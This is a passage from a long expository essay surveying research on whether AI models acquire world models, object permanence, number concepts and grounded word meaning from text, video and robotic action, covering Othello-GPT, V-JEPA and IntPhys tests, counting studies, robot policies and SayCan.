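Here *p*(**x**) is the probe's reading of the board, L is the difference between that reading and B′, and α is the step size. Compared with the legal moves on the edited board, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned the right moves for those boards from examples, so this is strong evidence that it works out moves from an internal record of the board.

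Li and Hopkins's team thought the model's record of the board had a complicated form because simple linear probes did badly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes work well when trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of "black" from "white", and they could then control the model's moves with simple vector arithmetic. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

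According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research shows that the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict moves. Tang's models did nothing similar with their boxes. This is probably because any part of an Othello board can affect which moves are legal next, so keeping the whole board up to date helps with almost every prediction, while few words in ordinary text depend on where a coin is.

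Othello-GPT shows that a learner can acquire a record of unmentioned things from sequences of symbols alone. It doesn't show that the record is about discs, because the same sequences could describe a grid of lights that switch each other on and off. The record also fades somewhat. Moderately powerful probes read a square less accurately when its state hadn't changed for a very long time.

### Good directions from an impossible map

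A model can make accurate predictions and do well on probes even when its internal record of the world is badly confused. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full.

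They therefore tested whether models treat different routes to the same situation alike. If *q*(*s*) is the situation that a sequence *s* leads to, and C(*s*) is the set of continuations the model allows after it, then

if *q*(*s*₁) = *q*(*s*₂), C(*s*₁) should equal C(*s*₂).

In Anna's case, it shouldn't matter whether she put the coin straight into the bowl or tipped it in from a cup, because the same things can happen to the coin next.

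Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys, and a probe could read its current intersection 91% of the time. But it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated equivalent routes alike. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, it completed 69% of journeys validly, down from 99%. A model trained on random walks was much less affected by detours, but it still scored only 0.50 on equivalent routes. The map the researchers reconstructed from its directions contained streets with impossible directions and streets that passed over others.

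In a retest of Othello-GPT, the model trained on random games passed, while one trained on human championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that lead to the same board. There were far more random games, which may explain part of the difference. In the taxi experiment, however, a larger model trained on ten times as many journeys along slightly varied shortest routes did no better on equivalent routes. The variety of the training data therefore seems to matter as well as the amount.

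This is a reason for caution about models trained on human writing because, like champions choosing moves, people write for a purpose and rarely describe pointless detours. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns that probes can make an internal model look sounder than it is, and cites work that found that even Othello-GPT's internal board is fragmented. The editing experiments still show that the model uses its record, but that record may not be consistent everywhere.

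### Do models make the A-not-B error?

Babies who make the A-not-B error search for a toy in its old hiding place. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested language models for a similar error. It gave them a series of solved two-option questions whose right answer was always A, then a question whose answer was B.

With 25 examples, Llama 3 8B scored 6% on mathematics questions, down from 36% with mixed answers. The 70-billion-parameter version fell only from 28% to 24%. On science questions, the small model dropped from 96% to 90% and the large one stayed at 100%. Asking the small model to explain its reasoning raised its mathematics score only to 18%.

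Han and colleagues attribute the models' errors to weak inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response, which is also a leading explanation of the infant error. However, the two errors probably have different causes. Infants do worse the longer they have to wait, whereas a model still has the whole question in its input when it answers. A is also a reasonable guess for a model that doesn't know the answer, after 25 examples in a row with the answer A. This would explain why accuracy fell most in mathematics, where Llama 3 8B scored below chance even when the example answers were mixed.

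The experiment contains no hidden object, so it doesn't test object permanence. A better test would be a story in which Anna repeatedly hides a coin in the cup and finds it there, then hides it in the bowl. Tang's story of the peach is closer to this than Han's questions are. CodeLlama's answers often left the peach out of its new box because the earlier removal still affected them. Llama 3.1 70B almost never made this error, so learning about objects from text doesn't make it unavoidable.

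## What learning from images and video adds

Video shows where a moving object goes and what it looks like when it comes back into view, which gives a model evidence of object permanence that writers rarely put into words. But vision does not always help, even with rating how strongly people associate words with the senses. On that task, models with vision did better than text-only ones in some comparisons and no better in others. The models in this section learn from images and video without acting, so they can help show whether sight alone supplies what text lacks.

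### Prediction error in place of looking time

Researchers can measure how wrong a video model's predictions are when it is shown an impossible event, and treat a large error as the equivalent of a baby's long look. They can't use looking time itself, because the model processes every frame it receives.

In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind published PLATO, an early system that researchers tested this way. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, describe it as learning about objects and physical expectations from visual experience. PLATO received outlines showing which pixels belonged to which object, whereas babies have to learn to separate objects themselves. Piloto and colleagues also released Physical Concepts, a set of matched possible and impossible videos that other researchers still use.

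Meta's V-JEPA learns without outlines. Each training step works like this:

1. The program hides a large block of a short video clip.
2. An encoder turns the visible part into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses them to predict the vectors of the hidden part.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the actual vectors of the hidden part, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

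V-JEPA predicts internal representations rather than pixels, so its encoder can leave out details that nobody can predict, such as how every leaf on a tree will move.

To test the trained model, researchers give it the first frames of a video and let it predict the rest:

surprise = mean |*p*(*f*(past)) − *f̄*(future)|.

Here *f* is the encoder, *p* is the predictor and *f̄* is the slowly updated copy. Suppose the vectors had only two entries, and the model predicted (0.9, 0.2) for the moment when a screen drops. If the ball is there and its actual vector is (0.8, 0.3), the surprise is 0.1. If the ball has vanished and the vector is (0.1, 0.4), the surprise is 0.5. The model passes a matched pair if the impossible video produces the larger surprise, so guessing would score 50%.

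### What V-JEPA learned by watching

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) reported in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys test. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two similar tests. On object permanence, a smaller version scored 86% on IntPhys, 71% on GRASP and 72% on InfLevel, compared with 51%, 54% and 53% for networks with random weights.

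Three other models did little better than untrained networks. VideoMAEv2 took the same test as V-JEPA but predicts pixels. Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro accept video but produce only text, so the researchers showed them the two videos together and asked which was impossible. This makes the comparison less fair, because a baby who looks longer when a ball vanishes might also fail if she had to answer a question about it.

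V-JEPA didn't need much variety in its training. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys. That is much less than the roughly 1,000 hours a four-month-old has been awake, although training repeated the videos about 2,000 times. A model with 115 million parameters scored above 85%. The kind of video mattered more. Tutorials on subjects such as cooking worked best, while a model trained on short clips of movements such as throwing something scored close to chance.

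Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. Their results support this for object permanence in simple scenes, but not for some other things infants seem to expect. On GRASP, V-JEPA was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting impossible collisions or solid objects passing through each other.

The collision result is discouraging for learning causality from video, since collisions are the simplest kind of cause to film. The researchers suggest that the model's frame rate may be too low, that collisions may be too rare in its training videos, or that a learner may have to act on objects to understand how they interact. Video also has the same basic problem as other passive data. Like Anna's written table, a film of her lamp and buzzer wouldn't show which one controls the other.

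### A harder test

Members of the same team then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 videos with realistic lighting and backgrounds. In many of them the camera moves, so an object can go out of sight because the camera has turned away. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path and either changes direction or goes straight on, with and without a brick obstacle in its way. Going straight on is impossible with the obstacle and normal without it, so a model that always rates the same movement as more surprising, regardless of the obstacle, gets only half the pairs right.

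These are percentages of correct answers:

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out videos | Permanence, fixed camera | Permanence, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 67.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 56.1 | 64.4 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | | 53.2 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| People | | 92.4 | 100 | 99.3 |

Meta keeps the answers to the held-out videos private. The permanence columns cover the public videos and show each model's best result over several settings, so they somewhat overstate performance. Even so, V-JEPA's near-perfect score on simple scenes did not carry over to realistic ones. Bordes and colleagues suggest that memory is one likely reason. Objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2, and V-JEPA typically processes only three or four seconds of video at a time.

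Results from 2026 are no better. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked four open models whether each public IntPhys 2 video was physically possible, and the models scored between 48% and 50%. Giving them relevant physical rules and descriptions of the scene raised the best score only to about 54%. None of the four is among the leading models of late 2026, so this is weak evidence about what the strongest systems can do. Probes did a little better in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), where classifiers trained on the internal activity of several video models identified impossible videos with roughly 55–68% accuracy.

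Models that generate video also have trouble with things that go out of view. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) reports that increasing the Wan model from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered its score from 0.66 to 0.62 for the state of things when they come back into view. Training aimed at the problem may help more than increasing a model's size. Zhang and colleagues built a corpus of 1.5 million examples about object permanence and solidity and trained an existing video generator further on it. The resulting model scored highest of its type on their 300-question exam.

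Internet video may be the wrong kind of experience. To test this, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of other video, scored 52% in the same study. The researchers suggest that models may also need data about the viewer's own movements and actions. They may be right, but the test can't show which training was better when every model scores near chance.

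### What raises the error

Babies sometimes look longer at an event for reasons other than its being impossible, and a model's prediction error can also be high for other reasons. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested V-JEPA 2 on a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a gap. In both settings, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and falling further is possible only through the gap.

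The experiment can be analysed in the same way as the drawbridge studies. Let L be the general level of error, T the effect of the ball's path (plus for stopping, minus for falling), and P the effect of impossibility (plus for impossible, minus for possible). The difference between the impossible and the possible video is then

on the platform: (L − T + P) − (L + T − P) = 2P − 2T

over the gap: (L + T + P) − (L − T − P) = 2P + 2T.

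Hristov and colleagues found a negative difference on the platform and a positive one over the gap. In this simple model, that can happen only if whether the ball stopped mattered more than whether the event was possible. When they set a single threshold for calling an event impossible, it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the platform. In other videos, replacing a moving scene with one frozen frame generally raised the error, even though nothing happens in a frozen frame.

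This doesn't invalidate V-JEPA's 98% on the original IntPhys, which also uses sets of four videos, so a preference for one path would have scored about 50%. The falling ball also tests support and solidity, and the original V-JEPA was already weak on solidity. But the falling-ball result shows that a large prediction error alone doesn't mean a model has detected something impossible.

Scores also depend on how researchers calculate them. For each property, Garrido's team chose the number of initial frames that gave each model its best result. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting throughout and reported a score of only 50.7% on GRASP for the original V-JEPA, although the two studies may have used different versions of the model.

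Xu and Cai looked at where in the picture the errors occurred. A V-JEPA model trained on the children's head-camera video scored about 80% on continuous motion in Physical Concepts when they averaged the error over the whole scene, but 54% when they counted only the places where the impossible event was visible. Much of its apparent success therefore came from elsewhere in the picture. The same change raised another V-JEPA model's score from 68% to 73%, so averaging over the whole scene can also understate a model's ability.

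### Answering questions about pictures

Most multimodal models answer questions in words, and researchers have tested many of them on what infants seem to know. The largest such study is *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about images and videos, covering 12 abilities that emerge at different ages in children. In one type of question about object permanence, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, and the model has to find the ball.

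The researchers tested 230 models, which as a group did worse on abilities that appear early in childhood than on those that appear later. GPT-4o scored 97% on questions about using tools, above the human average of 92%. On object permanence, people scored 88.1%, GPT-4o 52.9%, the reasoning model o1 57.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 32.4%. The best of the 30 or so models with published individual results, a version of InternVL3-78B, scored 74.1%. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

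Larger models were better at the abilities that develop late. Size helped significantly less for seven of the nine earlier ones, including object permanence, and larger models were worse at seeing a scene from someone else's position. Reasoning before answering made no significant difference for 10 of the 12 abilities. One explanation is that people write a lot about what tools are for but very little about which cup a ball is under after a shuffle. A model could then learn much about tools from text but would need good vision to track the ball.

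To test whether correct answers came from understanding, Li and colleagues paired 45 questions with altered versions that had the same wording but the opposite correct answer. For example, a photograph may show a bridge of constant width that looks narrower in the distance, while the altered picture could show a bridge that really does get narrower. A model that answers from the learned fact that bridges have a constant width will get the first right and the second wrong.

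Several models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original questions and worse than chance on the altered ones. Other models showed the opposite pattern. People did about equally well on both, but almost no model did. This is good evidence that some correct answers came from familiarity with the usual case. It is less clear that the models lacked the concept, because a model that couldn't detect the alteration would make the same mistakes.

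### Counting what is in a picture

Counting studies come closer to locating the failure, because researchers can compare the information in a model's internal activity with the number it gives. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Pang, Hou and colleagues trained a small model to count black stones in pictures of Go boards. The model learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training pictures never had more than 49 black stones. The researchers wanted to know whether it would apply the higher numbers to pictures.

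The model's ability to count characters did not extend to larger numbers of stones. It counted up to 99 characters and up to 49 stones perfectly, but its accuracy fell to zero with 50 or more stones. A child who understands counting can count 60 stones without having seen that many before.

The model still detected the stones. The researchers trained a probe to detect whether there was a black stone at each position, using only boards with up to 49 stones. Adding up the probe's detections gave the right total on boards with as many as 120 stones. On boards within the training range, masking the vectors for one to five stones lowered the model's answer by exactly the number masked, so the answer depended on those vectors.

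However, the researchers did the adding, so the probe shows that the model encoded each stone, but not that it had a total. A comparison task gives better evidence of a total. The model had to judge whether a picture and a list of characters contained the same number of items, and was right more than 70% of the time for 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%. It therefore had some information about quantities it could not name. Above 100, it did no better than guessing.

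Pang and colleagues conclude that the model learned separate number systems for pictures and text, with no general link between them. They report that the same step is the main source of error in Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model, on boards with up to 20 stones.

*Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven open models tested on 10,800 pictures of apples, butterflies, human figures and dots. Averaged over the four best models, accuracy was 95% for 1 to 4 objects, 86% for 5 to 20, and 52% for 20 to 100. Holding the total area of the objects constant didn't lower the scores, so these models were not just measuring how much of the picture the objects filled. The weaker models improved by 12 percentage points when the area was held constant, possibly because they were using the size of each object, which then shrinks as the number grows.

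In both the strong and the weak models, probes could read the number of objects early in the part that processes images. The weaker models lost this information later, in the language part, before answering. In the stronger models, the language part also tended to represent numerals in a clearer order, on a roughly logarithmic scale. What a model has learned about numbers from text may therefore affect how well it counts objects in pictures. But the evidence is correlational, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, and the weaker models were also mostly smaller or older.

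Models also miscount long rows of letters, so some of the difficulty must come from something other than connecting pictures to words. Video adds further demands. On the number questions in *VidNum* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 39% and 77%, depending on the question type and whether it reasoned first.

Adding images to a language model doesn't automatically give it a better concept of quantity. The image part can encode every object while the language part, which has number words and arithmetic, fails to use that information. The same may happen with hidden objects. V-JEPA, which has no language, detected impossible events in simple videos far better than the models that had to answer in words. But nobody has traced information about a hidden object through one of those models, as Pang and Fu did for number.

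### Do these tests measure concepts or eyesight?

A model could fail IntPhys 2 because it sees or remembers poorly, even if it has a concept of object permanence. Similarly, a person without glasses might fail to notice that a ball had vanished, but nobody would conclude that she thinks balls stop existing when they go out of sight. In the IntPhys 2 study, most of the models that answered in words did worse when they received more frames of each video, which suggests that they had trouble handling long inputs. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) leaves object permanence out of its own physics test because it also requires memory.

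One way to answer the objection is to describe the scene in words. Wang's team tried something similar by adding captions to the IntPhys 2 videos, which raised the four models' accuracy by only about two percentage points. But another vision model wrote the captions and could have missed the same events. Descriptions by people would be a better test. A model that answered correctly from a person's description but incorrectly from the video would have trouble either seeing the events or connecting what it saw to what it had learned from text. Text-only models can already follow objects through fairly complicated stories, so such trouble seems likely to explain many of the failures.

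The objection has less force as a defence of learning by sight alone. If vision were enough to teach object permanence, a model trained on more than a million hours of video should recognise it in realistic scenes, as people do. The results so far suggest that current models can learn the concept from video in simple conditions but don't apply it reliably outside them.

Training on video may improve a model's reference more than its competence. A cup affects a camera through light, without a writer in between. V-JEPA also avoids Cojocariu's objection, because its training compares its predictions with an encoding of what the camera recorded, not with a human rater's beliefs. Training on video alone would not satisfy Harnad, because the model has never physically interacted with the objects in the video.

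## What acting through a robot adds

A robot can see a cup and move it, so it comes closer to the direct contact Harnad asks for than a model that only reads or watches. To find out what acting contributes, researchers have to compare a learner that acts with one that gets the same images and words without acting. A comparison with a text-only learner would be even more useful, because it could show whether text is enough.

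### Counting with an arm

Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026), in *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, compared networks with and without movement signals. They recorded a robot arm with a camera on its wrist as it visited between 1 and 10 coloured balls. Each of the 1,188 recordings contains one image and one set of joint positions per ball. A network received these one step at a time and had to name the number of balls at the end. It also had to predict the positions of two of the arm's joints along the way, so training reduced a combined error:

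L = L(count) + λL(movement),

where λ sets how much the movement predictions matter. Other networks received only images and had only to name the number.

The result that Shangguan and colleagues emphasise comes from training on a tenth of the data, or 94 recordings. The network with movement signals was right 96.8% of the time, and the one with only images 60.6%. But the vision part of both networks had already been trained on photographs of objects, which helped the first network and harmed the second. These are the percentages of correct counts with and without that pretraining:

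| Network | Pretrained on photographs | 10% of data | 50% of data | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and movement | No | 90.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Images and shuffled movement | No | 90.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Images only | No | 75.4 | 94.7 | 97.6 |
| Images and movement | Yes | 96.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Images and shuffled movement | Yes | 96.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Images only | Yes | 60.6 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

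The comparison without pretraining is fairer. In that comparison, movement signals gave an advantage of about 15 percentage points with a tenth of the data but only 2.4 with all of it, so they mainly reduced the amount of data the network needed.

The shuffled rows help explain why. For these, Shangguan and colleagues randomly reassigned the joint positions among the recordings in each training batch, so one recording's images went with another's movements. The network's movement predictions got worse, but its counting did not. They conclude that the movements carried no useful information about number. They think the extra task of predicting movement helped by pushing the network towards smoother and simpler internal states.

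The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the network with movement signals counted steps. The arm stopped once at each ball, so a recording of seven balls has seven steps. This network was recurrent, so it had a running summary that could keep count. The networks without movement signals had no such summary. They received either the last image or an average of all the images, and averaging removes the number of steps. Shuffling the movements doesn't change the number of steps. The recurrent network's internal activity also looks like a step counter, since it moved around a circle during each recording and ended about 31 degrees further on for each extra ball. The study didn't include a recurrent network trained on images alone, which would show whether movement matters at all.

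Counting steps would still be a way of counting balls, but the arm followed a planned route that took it to each ball in turn. Language models have difficulty going through identical items one by one in long rows of letters. Acting could help a learner do this, but here the route did it for the network. A text with one word per ball visited would also have the right number of steps. None of the networks learned from text alone, so the experiment can't show that text would have been worse.

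Shangguan and colleagues build on a 2019 experiment by Di Nuovo and James McClelland. In that experiment, a network first learned to output the finger positions with which iCub, a child-like robot, shows each number from one to nine. It then learned to recognise recordings of the spoken numbers. With the smallest training set, it was right 54% of the time after one pass through the data, compared with 40% for a network that had first learned to output random values. By the end of training, the two networks scored 87% and 85%. In a separate test with nearly 28,000 recordings, learning the finger positions first made no real difference.

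So the content of a bodily signal did matter there, at least early in training. This fits the shuffling result, because raised fingers show how many things there are, while the angle of an arm mostly shows where a ball is. But a code of nine digits, with four 1s and five 0s for the number four, worked about as well as the fingers, so the signal didn't have to come from a hand. It helped because it grows with the number, as written tally marks do.

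### Learning words by carrying them out

Robots can also learn what instructions mean while learning to move. In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues trained a network on sentences such as "put green on blue" and recordings of a real robot arm handling coloured blocks. They left some of the 40 combinations of five colours and eight actions out of training, then tested whether the network could generate the right images and joint movements from the matching sentences.

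When trained on about 80% of the combinations, the network did better on the rest if there were 40 combinations in total than if there were 9. It did poorly in both cases when trained on only 40%. Its vectors for sentences about similar actions were close together whatever the colour of the block, which probably helped it recombine familiar words. But no robot carried out the movements, and the researchers warn that a one-pixel error in the small images could put the gripper several centimetres off.

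In a follow-up, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, let a simulated robot learn by trial and error. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible commands, such as "push left red pillar", and the robot trained on 60 of them. Training favoured actions with a high value of

*r* + D(*q* ‖ *p*) + H.

Here *r* is the reward for carrying out the command, and H is higher when movements are more varied. The middle term is the curiosity reward, which measures how far a new observation shifts the robot's estimate of what is happening, from *p* to *q*. In a simplified case, a robot that gave a pole a 50% chance of toppling and saw it topple would earn ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, while one that was already 95% sure would earn only 0.05.

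The curious robot succeeded on 85% of the commands it had not trained on. A robot without the curiosity reward reached 41% in the same time and 81% after twice as much training, so curiosity mostly made learning faster. Variety also mattered. *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, a news article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, gives a success rate of only 25% for robots with 48 possible combinations.

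Tinker and colleagues wanted to explain how infants learn language from little experience when language models need billions of words. The robot is weak evidence about this because it had only 17 words to learn. Both robots in the main comparison also acted, so the result shows that choosing informative actions helps, but not that a learner needs a body. The benefit of variety isn't specific to robots either, since the network that learned causal strategies by imitating an expert's records also generalised better after seeing more causal structures.

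### Do action and text produce the same map?

If acting teaches something that text can't, a system trained to act might organise words differently from a language model. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained a network to imitate a program that follows instructions such as "pick up the blue key" as it moves around a small grid. The network started with no knowledge of the words. The researchers compared its vectors for 108 instructions with those of other models. For each pair of models, they counted how many of each instruction's nearest neighbours were the same in both.

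The network shared about 70% of its 15 nearest neighbours with three language models, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, compared with about 14% expected for random vectors. The language models shared 83–93% with one another. Among models that had learned from images, the network's overlap was 66% with BLIP and 31% with CLIP. Milano and Nolfi take this as evidence that language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

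The agreement may be much shallower than that. The 108 instructions combine six verb phrases, three nouns and six colours, so each verb phrase appears in 18 instructions, and so does each colour. Suppose two models group the instructions by verb phrase but order the neighbours within each group at random. Each instruction then has 17 neighbours in its group, and the models will share *k*/17 of its *k* nearest neighbours. Grouping by colour gives the same figures:

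| Neighbours compared | Random vectors | Same groups, random order within them | Action network and language models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 29% | 25% |
| 10 | 9% | 59% | 47% |
| 15 | 14% | 88% | 69% |

The observed overlap is roughly four-fifths of the figure for shared groups in every row. Two models could therefore produce results like these by mostly agreeing on which instructions share a word, without agreeing on finer distinctions. The overlap is some evidence of similar organisation, but weak evidence that text gives a model what a robot learns by acting. Milano and Nolfi caution that their measures don't test whether the representations have the same function or grounding.

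### When a robot doesn't need its instructions

A robot that picks up the milk when someone types "pick up the milk" may have connected the word to the thing, or it may have learned only that milk is what one picks up in that scene. To tell these apart, Xie and Alanwar gave conflicting cues to robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They placed the policy OpenVLA-OFT in the starting scene for one simulated task and gave it the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene.

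In one set of tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so only the instruction identified the task. When the instruction was replaced with another, OpenVLA-OFT followed the new one in 97% of trials. In another set, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so the layout alone identified the task. There it followed the new instruction in at most 1% of trials and did the scene's usual task in nearly all the others, even when the new instruction named a different object in plain view. It did the usual task just as reliably when the instruction was gibberish. A single policy trained on both sets behaved the same way, so the difference doesn't come from using separately trained networks.

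Training also affects whether a policy follows instructions. When the layout identified the task, a second policy, π0.5, followed the new instruction in 28% of trials, did the usual task in 30% and completed neither in 42%. Xie and Alanwar also trained a policy on images with a coloured square in the corner that identified the task. It still followed substituted instructions 92% of the time, ignoring the square. They think the underlying model had already learned to use language, so the policy could fit the training data using the instructions, without learning the new cue.

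*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with instructions that were rare or absent in training. Three policies carried out such instructions in familiar scenes only 0.4%, 9.6% and 13.2% of the time, and did the scene's usual task in 45–79% of trials. With no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the usual task 69% of the time. When the researchers removed the object the policies had learned to handle in each scene, average success on one group of new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had therefore been keeping the policies from doing tasks they could sometimes do.

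Some of the failure comes from policies giving too little weight to information they have. Fang and colleagues ran π0.5 with and without the instruction, then exaggerated the difference between the two movements:

*a* = *a*(without) + ω[*a*(with) − *a*(without)].

Setting ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence. Doing so raised success on new instructions from 13% to 17% without further training, and to 22% when a separate network supplied the movement for the case with no instruction.

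These results matter for Harnad's idea of direct grounding because they show that a robot can see and handle an object skilfully while the word for it has no effect on what the robot does. Physical contact is therefore not enough to connect words to things. A robot's success at following instructions is good evidence of a connection only if changing the words changes what it does, as happens with OpenVLA-OFT when the scene alone doesn't determine the task.

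### Causes and hidden objects

These experiments reveal much less about causality and object permanence. Every push by Tinker's robot is a causal intervention, and the robot learns to predict what it will sense next. But the experiment never tests whether the robot can tell a cause from something that merely accompanies the effect. Such a test wouldn't need a robot, since a text-only model can also intervene by typing commands.

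Vijayaraghavan's network comes a little closer to tracking objects. It has two visual memories, and when the arm moves a block, the block's image disappears from one and appears in the other. Removing either memory roughly doubled the error in the images the network generated. This is evidence that a record of the moving object helps a robot predict a scene, but the task doesn't require the robot to find a block it can no longer see.

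Milano and Nolfi's network controls a robot without any memory of earlier images. It chooses each action from the instruction and the current image, which shows only the nearby part of the grid. The robot still reached or picked up the right object in about 85% of trials, although the network could not represent that a ball was still there once it left view.

In a 2019 system by Michael Danielczuk and colleagues, a robot arm moves objects aside in a bin until it finds a target buried underneath. The designers gave the system the task of finding that target, so the assumption that a buried object still exists came from them. Testing whether acting teaches object permanence would require a robot that starts without this assumption.

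Video training can also prepare a system to act. Xie and Alanwar describe how V-JEPA 2, after training on ordinary video, needed fewer than 62 hours of robot video to guide arms in two laboratories. It picked up and placed objects with 65–80% success, depending on the object. But V-JEPA 2 scored little above chance at recognising impossible events in realistic videos. A system can therefore be useful for moving objects without showing a dependable grasp of object permanence.

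### Plans written from text

Text-trained models can also plan a robot's actions without learning to control its movements. In 2022, Wenlong Huang and colleagues asked language models to list the steps of household tasks. Large models broke the tasks down sensibly without further training, but many of their steps didn't match any action available in the simulated home. Replacing each step with a similar available action made more of the plans executable, but sometimes less correct.

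Later that year, researchers at Google addressed this problem with a system called SayCan, which scores each skill the robot has:

score = P(the skill helps with the request) × P(the skill would succeed now).

A language model supplies the first probability, and a component trained on robot skills supplies the second. Suppose Anna asks the robot to clean up spilled tea. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "go to the sponge" 0.3. If the robot is across the room, these actions might have success probabilities of 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the sponge first.

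Such planning is evidence that models learn from text which actions cause which results and what order to take them in. It is weaker evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar causes, because people have written many instructions for cleaning up spills. The model doesn't learn from its training text where the sponge is today, but that is a gap in its information about the room, not in its concepts. A person planning the job over the telephone would have the same gap.

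Unusual uses of objects are a better test, because a model is less likely to have read the answer. Someone who has forgotten her pillow can fill an old sweater with leaves, but not with water. Cameron Jones and colleagues tested language models on sentences like these in *Distributional semantics still can't account for affordances* (2022). Only GPT-3 distinguished workable actions from unworkable ones, and it accounted for about a third of the difference in people's judgements. Milano and Nolfi cite the study as evidence that language models can infer which actions are possible, despite its title. GPT-3 is an old model, so its weak result is a poor guide to what current models can infer from text.
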